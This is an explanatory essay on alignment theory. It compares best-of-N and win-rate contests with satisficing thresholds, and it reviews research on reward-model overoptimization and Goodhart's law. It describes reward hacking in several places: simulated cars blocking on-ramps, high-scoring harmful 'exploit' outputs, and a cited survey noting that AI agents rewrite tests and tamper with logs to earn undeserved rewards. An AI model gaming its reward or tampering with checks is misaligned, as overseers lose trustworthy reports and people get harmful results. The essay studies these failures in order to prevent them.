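# Alignment as a contest between outputs or as a search for an acceptable output

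## Two ways to say what a good output is

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its designers and users want. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, most of that work concerns the text the model produces in reply to a prompt. A model trained on huge amounts of text, and then on examples of instructions carried out well, writes fluently and does broadly what people ask. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that its answers may still be toxic, deceptive or otherwise harmful. Developers therefore add a further step that moves the model towards better answers.

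To improve a model's outputs, developers first have to define a good output. They can define it as one that is better than the alternatives, or as one that reaches a set level of quality regardless of the alternatives. They use both definitions, often in the same system. The difference matters most when the measure of quality is inaccurate for some outputs, which is nearly always the case.

### Policies, scores and pressure

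A policy assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. A language model is a policy, and it can answer the same question differently because it samples each answer from these probabilities. The reference policy, or base distribution, is the starting point for optimization. It is usually the model before alignment, but it can also describe ordinary human behaviour, such as how people drive.

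True value is how good an output is by the standard the designers care about. Nobody can measure it directly for millions of outputs, so developers optimize a proxy score instead. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Both the judgements and the training are noisy, so its scores contain errors.

Measuring the gap between score and value requires a stand-in for true value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the data used to train smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the researchers could get both scores for any output. This let them measure overoptimization, where more optimization raises the proxy score while the true value falls. But a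 gold model is also learned, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), who used the same method in *Correlated Proxies*, found that enough optimization could make their gold model give high scores to bad outputs.

Laidlaw and his colleagues also give a clear case of a sensible proxy going wrong. In a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The designer cares about total commuting time but rewards average speed, because in ordinary driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars that optimize speed alone learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely and average speed rises, while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and his colleagues define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less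 true reward than the base policy did. The base policy's true reward is thus a natural zero line, below which the designer would have done better to leave the system alone.

Optimization pressure is how far selection or training pushes outputs towards high proxy scores. Researchers usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the reference policy π₀. For one prompt, summing over outputs y,

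KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Suppose only two answers exist, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A new policy that gives A 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A policy that always gives A has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.693, and one identical to the reference has a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in the 90/10 case changes the result to 0.511.

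In training, KL divergence serves as a penalty or as a limit. With a penalty, the developer maximizes the average proxy score minus λ times the divergence, so a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the reference. With a limit, the developer maximizes the average score while keeping the divergence within a fixed amount. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that the two are equivalent because each value of λ corresponds to some limit. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of every output by e^(score/λ) and rescales so that the total is one. If A scores one point more than B, a λ of about 0.455 gives the 90/10 split above, and a λ of 0.2 gives A more than 99% of the time.

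Best-of-N optimizes for the proxy score without any training, by drawing N outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one that scores highest. By the formula Gao and colleagues use, its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 nats for two draws, about 6 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model by trial and reward, produced far more divergence for a similar change in score. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without changing either score, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

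### A winner or an acceptable option

A contest ranks outputs and keeps the winner. Best-of-N, for example, samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual measure for comparing whole policies is the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers one policy's output to another's on the same prompt. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write it as the average probability that the judge prefers the model's output, taken over draws of a prompt, an output from the model, and an output from a competing policy they call the anchor. A policy has a win rate of one half against itself.

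In a search for an acceptable output, someone sets a level in advance. The search then goes through options and stops at the first that meets that level, regardless of how it compares with options the search never reached.

A contest is easier to judge, because the judge only has to say which of two outputs is better, not how good either one is. But it always produces a winner, even when every output is poor. Monteiro Paes and his colleagues describe an answer that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then supplies the malicious instructions anyway. It may well beat an answer that supplies them without the preamble, but it is still unacceptable. Requiring outputs to reach a set level can rule out both. However, someone then has to choose that level on a scale where the numbers are meaningful, and the search may find no output that passes. Once an output passes, the rule also doesn't account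 for how much better the next one might have been.

This second approach is called satisficing, a term that comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who used it in a 1956 paper on how organisms choose. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) had already described the procedure, using the sale of a house as an example. The seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive in sequence, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before the next comes. Simon himself raises the objection that although $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, any sensible seller would take the larger sum. One of his replies is that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. Another is that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, can be a fair approximation.

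Simon meant satisficing to solve a problem of limited information and limited computation. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traces the idea to a 1934–35 field study in Milwaukee, where two public bodies jointly ran the city's playgrounds. They seemed to agree about the aims of the programme but quarrelled over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. Under textbook economics, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two, but nobody could measure what either kind of spending produced. Classical theory required the chooser to know every alternative, work out its consequences and value them all on one consistent scale, whereas satisficing required only an aspiration level and a way to search. In two middle-game chess positions, Simon estimated that looking for clearly won positions cut about 10²⁴ legal lines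 of play to fewer than a hundred. In his account, the aspiration level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

Simon's seller has a sound measure of an offer, because the seller wants money and can count it. The hard part is finding a better offer. For an AI system the difficulty is closer to the reverse, since a computer can easily search through outputs but the score that guides the search may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes Simon on people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". Alignment researchers who borrow his idea worry about a system that is able to maximize but maximizes the wrong thing.

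The case for satisficing in alignment therefore needs other support, and economics offers some indirect support. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When no one can determine the best action, satisficing can do better than more complex strategies. Using an imperfect score seems closer to the second situation, because designers cannot list in advance the outputs on which it fails. But if the acceptable level is set on that proxy score, an output that wrongly scores above the level will still pass.

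Simon says in his lecture that decision makers can satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He held that neither way is better in general. By this definition, maximizing a reward model would be satisficing of a sort, since it finds the exact optimum for a simplified picture of what people want, though the word ordinarily covers only the search for something good enough.

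### Where each framing can enter

Developers choose between the framings at three separate points, and a choice at one leaves the others open.

The first is the training objective. Standard practice maximizes the average proxy score under a KL penalty. Zhang and Ranganath classify this as a contest, although it does not look like one. Standard practice relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance a judge prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Under that assumption, raising the average score amounts to raising a transformed win rate. A developer who wants to search for an acceptable output instead can make the reward depend on whether an output passes a set level.

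The distinction also applies when the model answers. The model stays as it is, and a procedure around it selects which output the user sees. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring output, while a satisficing rule would keep the first acceptable one. Mixtures are common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, machine-learning engineers often pick one metric to optimize, such as a classifier's accuracy, and only require the rest, such as its running time, to be good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does the same with a language model as it writes, maximizing a primary objective, such as helpfulness, subject to minimum levels on others, such as harmlessness.

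The evidence given there for a minimum level comes from a small trial. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 responses to each prompt and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about nine in ten of the responses scoring −12 or above to be harmless. This supports the idea that requiring a minimum score can replace seeking the highest one, at least for responses produced by ordinary sampling. The trial did not test whether a score of −12 would indicate harmlessness as reliably if a search had aimed for high scores.

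An evaluator can measure how often the finished model beats a rival or how often its outputs meet a standard. Zhang and Ranganath proved a result that favours the first measure. They require an evaluation to agree with the judge when comparing two fixed outputs, and to weight every comparison by how often its prompt and outputs occur. Only the win rate, or a version that passes each preference probability through an increasing function, meets both conditions. The proof assumes that comparisons are the only information about quality. If the evaluator also has an outside standard, such as a rule that no answer may contain usable instructions for a crime, other measures become legitimate.

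Papers often use one framing at one of these points and the other framing at another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* uses minimum levels to select outputs but reports success mainly as a contest. With GPT-4 as judge, its method's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% better than the leading rival method's, while its answers kept to the harmlessness level. A claim that thresholds are safer than contests, or the reverse, therefore means little unless we know the point at which the threshold or contest operates.

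### One imperfect score for every method

An invented case with four kinds of output lets us apply each method to the same score. For some prompt, the reference policy behaves as follows.

| Kind of output | Probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| Excellent | 9% | 8 | 8 |
| Exploit | 1% | 10 | −50 |

An exploit is an output that gets a high score it doesn't deserve, such as an answer that looks excellent but does serious harm. The proxy scores the other 99 in 100 outputs exactly right, which makes it more accurate than any real reward model. The average true value of the reference policy is 0.50 × 2 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × (−50) = 3.22. A pure maximizer of the proxy always produces the exploit, because nothing else scores 10, so it gets a true value of −50. The exploit's rarity and the size of its harm are both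 assumptions, and different choices could change which method does better.

The two framings can be compared by which one loses less true value as optimization pressure grows, given the same reference policy and the same imperfect score. Loss is measured from the reference policy's average, which is 3.22 in the invented case, in line with Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. KL divergence can track pressure within one method, but the proxy score reached is often a fairer measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found best-of-N and reinforcement learning much more alike when compared by proxy score than by KL divergence. The comparison also has to count gains, because a method that never leaves the reference policy loses nothing but never produces more than 9% excellent answers.

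## How optimization pressure breaks an imperfect score

In the invented case, the proxy is wrong about one output in a hundred, and the damage depends on how strictly the developer selects. If the developer draws outputs from the reference policy and keeps those that score 5 or more, the lower-scoring half is removed and average true value rises from 3.22 to 4.44. With a required score of 8, one kept output in ten is an exploit and the average drops to 2.2. With a required score of 10, only exploits pass and the average is −50. Keeping the highest-scoring of N draws follows a similar pattern as N grows, because a larger set of draws is more likely to include an exploit.

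A contest applies more pressure by adding competing outputs, and a search for an acceptable output applies more by raising the score an output must reach. Both select on the same score, so the question for both is whether the true value of the selected outputs declines as selection gets stricter.

### Noise and extremes

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

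Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height goes with ability, but the tallest candidates are not the best players. In the simplest model, an output's score is its true value plus independent noise, so a top score reflects some quality and some luck. If both parts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score brings an expected gain in true value equal to

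variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise).

If true value and noise have equal variances, an output that scores four points above average is, on average, two points better than average. The score overstates the difference, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average, so this kind of noise cannot make average true value fall as we select for higher scores.

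In extremal Goodhart, optimization pressure moves outputs into a range where the old relation between score and value no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data that trained a reward model, so the model rewards length without limit, even though extra length stops helping past some point. *Embedded Agency* warns that this failure is harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

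Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In experiments, the effects of causal Goodhart look much like those of noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and tampering with logs among the ways AI agents obtain undeserved rewards.

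### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the decline carefully, using language models from the GPT-3 family. They trained each proxy on 90,000 pairs of outputs and then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against it. The gold score, their stand-in for true value, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

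best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score improves early on, and β sets how soon the improvement reverses. On the best-of-N curve, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, the KL divergence at zero gain is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The larger ratio doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because reinforcement learning increases KL divergence much faster.

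Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and later. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart and treat noise as reducing the early slope. In their setting, a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

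The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten draws was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred draws, it was a description of a tornado, with a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly better than the sponge's.

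Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs alone, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure, the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not stop the decline in win rates.

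### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true value grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

Their model treats the true values of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of these outputs relevant. The reference policy chooses among relevant outputs without knowing their values, whereas the optimized policy can use the comparisons. For every such policy,

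gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, one of which comes from the KL budget K. For any positive t, a standard inequality about relative entropy limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this limit, at σ√(2K). Equivalently, raising the mean of a normal distribution by g requires at least g²/(2σ²) nats of KL divergence.

The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and the data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those yields an average result. On average, at most 2pM of the outputs in the data are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that could identify the best of them would gain no more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The gain cannot exceed the lower of the two ceilings.

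Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of √2 of the bound when both budgets are large. The designer picks about √(2M) outputs and compares every pair to rank them all. The policy then takes a random group of about e^K relevant outputs and returns the highest-ranked one. Noisy comparisons don't change the rate of growth.

Suppose one output in a hundred is relevant to a prompt and the developer has 300,000 comparisons. The data ceiling is then about 4.2σ, and the KL ceiling reaches it at a budget of 8.7 nats. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling only to about 4.7σ and the useful budget to 11 nats. The KL budget K should therefore grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, while a larger one risks exploiting errors in the proxy without raising the ceiling. For best-of-N, N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant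 comparisons. This rule gives a growth rate but not an exact stopping point, because nobody knows p for a real model.

The theory predicts that gains level off, but not that they fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, an output's proxy score is its expected true value given all the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers average true value, because the score already discounts for uncertainty. Overoptimization requires a proxy that scores some outputs higher than the data justify, as trained reward models do.

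The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score at any amount of selection.

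| Proxy and labels | Fit of √(log M), R² | Fit of log M, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 |

The table covers best-of-N. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. With the 4B proxy and noiseless labels, √(log M) had an R² of 0.972 and fitted better than log M. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, R² was only 0.803 for growth in proportion to √M and only 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. The fit remained close even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. Reweighting the responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave nearly the same results.

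This is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish steeply. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, since each fit uses ten trained models and plain log M fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they support the stopping rule only indirectly. The experiments did not include human labels or train a policy. But the gold scores were visibly skewed on the prompts that the researchers examined, so the pattern does not seem to need perfectly normal distributions.

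### When a KL budget fails to protect

Normal distributions have thin tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed instead. It models the score as true value plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Financial returns are a familiar example.

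If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, they prove that some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy copies the reference almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Producing scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average by at least 10 and adds about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Producing scores above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10 but adds only about 0.0003 nats. With a thin tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), each change would add about 10 nats.

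A policy can get enormous scores with hardly any increase in the KL penalty. When those scores come from error and true value has a thin tail, the policy is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it does great harm. They prove that these policies exist but do not claim that training will always find them. Such policies cannot exist if the reward is bounded.

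Suppose the error is thin-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Then, as the developer weakens the KL penalty, the average true value of the best policy grows without limit.

The same division holds for thresholds. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that accepts any output scoring at least t, which they suggest as a model of a satisficing agent choosing at random among acceptable actions. If error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted outputs returns to that of the reference policy as t rises, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. If the error's tail is thin enough, average true value instead grows without limit. Replacing a contest with a threshold therefore doesn't protect against heavy-tailed error if the threshold keeps rising. These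 theorems don't establish how a fixed, moderate threshold performs.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 outputs from an ordinary chat model looked roughly normal. An automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could usefully exploit, because producing the best one 1% of the time would require over 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors, though a stronger search might still find extreme ones.

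Thin-tailed, independent error should prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true value. They give an example in which true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for outputs within 1 of the average, where it has noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise has thin tails and averages zero at every true value. Yet nearly all extreme scores come from outputs near the average, so as the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass it approaches a limit no higher than 1.

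Other work also shows that the form of the dependence matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had assumed independent error. They found only a weak effect when it is normal, but when its power-law tail is thicker than the goal's, higher scores go with lower true value among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped independence. They first let true value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs scoring above a high level m, average true value is then about

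m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between true value and score. If the score is positively correlated with true value among ordinary outputs, selecting for higher scores therefore keeps improving true value at the extremes, even though the score becomes useless for ranking the very best outputs. With this simple kind of dependence, true value cannot rise and then fall.

In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and depends on true value, with large errors most likely on the worst outputs. The average true value is 1 before selection and approaches zero, its minimum, as the required score rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so measuring tails alone would rank the risks incorrectly. They constructed this example for its mathematics, and how often real reward models err this way is an open question.

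### The information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a developer would need to improve the proxy until full optimization pressure becomes safe. In the paper's model, a designer fixes an objective in advance, and a highly capable agent learns about its environment and finds the policy that maximizes the objective. The objective scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about.

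They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that expertly maximizes an unrelated objective is much worse, because it rearranges the world for no good reason. Catastrophe means ending up below a safety threshold s that lies between these two levels. To stay at or above s on average, the objective must carry at least

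D(s, u) / a

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here u is the average value of maximizing the best unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and u. The attainability a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for.

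Roughly, D measures the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/a is the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify, since most will turn out to be unreachable. If s is 0.5, u is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Under their formula, D reaches a terabyte only if u is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, so the conclusion depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare.

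The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout, and that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. Real reward models, however, are trained to generalize from some outcomes to others. Marklund and colleagues respond with a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and only the groups are independent. If all the outcomes in a group are reachable in the same environments, the bound stays as large as before. But if designers can describe one broad group of acceptable outcomes that the agent can nearly always reach, such as leaving the grid as it is, a is close to one and the multiplier disappears. The case for catastrophe is therefore strongest when no familiar outcome is acceptable and the agent must achieve something new.

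Better testing does not solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who can guarantee that a proxy rarely differs from human values by more than a small amount. In a bounded world with continuous values, for any such guarantee, there is a proxy that meets it but drives human value to its minimum when fully optimized. The proof constructs this proxy by copying human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state.

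Cross and colleagues illustrate a simpler version with a railway junction that an agent can leave in four states. The proxy gives the right values to three of them, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but scores a train crash at 1.0 when its true value is 0. An agent that maximizes the proxy always causes the crash. One that picked evenly among states scoring at least 0.7 would cause it a third of the time, which is still unacceptable. The researchers stress that their construction is not natural and proves only that such proxies exist. Estimating the danger would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce.

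Designers who cannot make the proxy safe for full pressure can limit the pressure. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that maximizes λ times the expected proxy score minus its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give better results than no pressure, as long as some of those uninformed policies are actually better than others. Where the information limit also makes full pressure catastrophic, moderate pressure does better than either extreme. In the invented case, likewise, requiring a score of 5 does better than requiring nothing or requiring 10.

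Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good combination of proxy and λ exists, but developers usually already have a particular proxy and need to know how far to optimize it. The stopping rule from Aouad and colleagues gives the rate at which the budget should grow with data, assuming that true values are normally distributed and independent. Marklund and colleagues describe staying close to a base policy and stopping training early as the usual ways to limit optimization pressure, but both also limit how much good the agent can do.

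## Win rate as the training objective

A reward model learns to score outputs from people's choices between pairs of them. Several research groups have proposed skipping the score and training the policy directly to win those comparisons. This makes the contest explicit and changes how a judge's mistakes lead to bad outputs.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers y to another output y′ at

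P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

An output wins 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Developers fit the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score under a KL penalty. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The model assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. The first two win rates also determine the third. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so A must beat C about 77.8% of the time.

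A group of judges can break this rule even if each judge is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with a voting paradox that goes back to Condorcet in 1785. Suppose 40% of judges rank three outputs A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Under Bradley–Terry, A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, B's must exceed C's by 0.85, and C's must exceed A's by 0.41. Together, these gaps would put A's score 2.1 points above itself, so no set of scores fits.

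A reward model trained on such data still produces scores, but they depend on which pairs people compared. If the data cover only A against B and B against C, A gets the highest score and the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when A actually loses to C 60% of the time. If the data cover only B against C and A against C, B gets the highest score.

Such cycles are possible, but how much they matter in practice is less clear. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from 1954 that the preferences of whole populations can be intransitive. Zhang and Ranganath's experiments give an indirect measure. They trained two models to predict the same judge's choices, a reward model that scores outputs one at a time and a pairwise model that sees both outputs together. On the OpenAssistant data, where people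 had ranked the outputs in a single order, the reward model was right 82.8% of the time and the pairwise model 80.5%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has no such ranking, the reward model was right 81.4% of the time and the pairwise model 85.2%. A single score therefore seems to lose some information on ordinary data, but not much, and cycles may not be the only reason.

### A fixed opponent

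Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote down a general objective for learning from comparisons. The policy π produces an output y, a fixed opponent produces y′, and training maximizes

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, τ sets the weight of the KL penalty, and Ψ is an increasing function that the designer chooses. If Ψ is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), and Bradley–Terry holds, the objective is the one that RLHF maximizes, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the win rate minus the penalty. Its best policy is

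π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(w(y)/τ) / Z,

where w(y) is the win rate of output y against the opponent and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The two choices of Ψ differ most when the judge is nearly certain. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning adds 0.009 to the win rate but 2.3 to the log-odds. An output that the judge always prefers has infinite log-odds, and no KL penalty can offset an infinite reward. An output can get infinite log-odds by accident, for example when it appears in a single recorded comparison and wins it.

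Azar and colleagues turned the win-rate version into a training method called identity preference optimization (IPO). For each recorded pair, IPO measures how much the policy has raised the preferred output's log-probability above the reference, and subtracts the same quantity for the rejected output. The loss is proportional to the squared distance between this gap and 1/(2τ), so widening the gap beyond that size increases the loss. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common direct alignment method, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues showed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit where IPO does not.

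The best output against a fixed opponent may depend on which opponent is chosen. In the cycle above, C is the best reply to an opponent that always gives A, and B is the best reply to one that always gives C. Against an opponent that picks evenly among the three, A does best, with a win rate of 53%. Zhang and Ranganath proved that when Bradley–Terry holds and there is no KL penalty, the policy that wins most against one opponent also wins most against every other.

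### An opponent that improves

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, let the opponent adapt. Their objective is a game between two policies:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

The first player chooses π to maximize its win rate, the second chooses π′ to minimize that rate, and each receives a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Munos and colleagues proved that exactly one equilibrium exists when the penalty weight τ is positive. Without the penalties, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

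If one output beats every other with a majority of judges, the equilibrium without penalties always gives that output. A cycle has no such output. A policy that always gives A loses to C 60% of the time, and policies that always give B or always give C are even easier to beat. The equilibrium gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and wins half the time against each output.

Munos and colleagues see this mixture as an advantage because it gives a divided population a range of outputs, in proportions that shift gradually as the groups change in size. A policy that maximizes a reward would give everyone the same output, and might switch to a different one after a tiny change in the population. Pásztor and colleagues object that the randomness is unwelcome in applications that need consistent answers.

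Munos and colleagues use an algorithm called Nash-MD to find the equilibrium. At each step, the current policy moves towards outputs that beat a blend of itself and the reference policy. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. The proof covers a version that adjusts the probability of each output separately, which a language model can only approximate.

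They also trained language models to summarize text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the results.

| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Fixed opponent (the starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, opponent close to the current policy | 98.2% | 59.8% |

Munos and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking of methods, since they did not tune each method separately. In support of this warning, the model trained specifically to beat the starting model did so less often than any other trained model did, probably partly because of difficulties in training.

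### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath hold that preference learning should be understood through win rate, because it is the only evaluation that comparison data alone can support. They therefore set two tests for a training objective. Win rate-correspondence requires that any improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. Win rate-consistency requires that the best solution to the objective has the highest possible win rate. An objective that is itself a win rate passes both tests, and if a KL penalty is added, it still passes slightly weaker versions of them.

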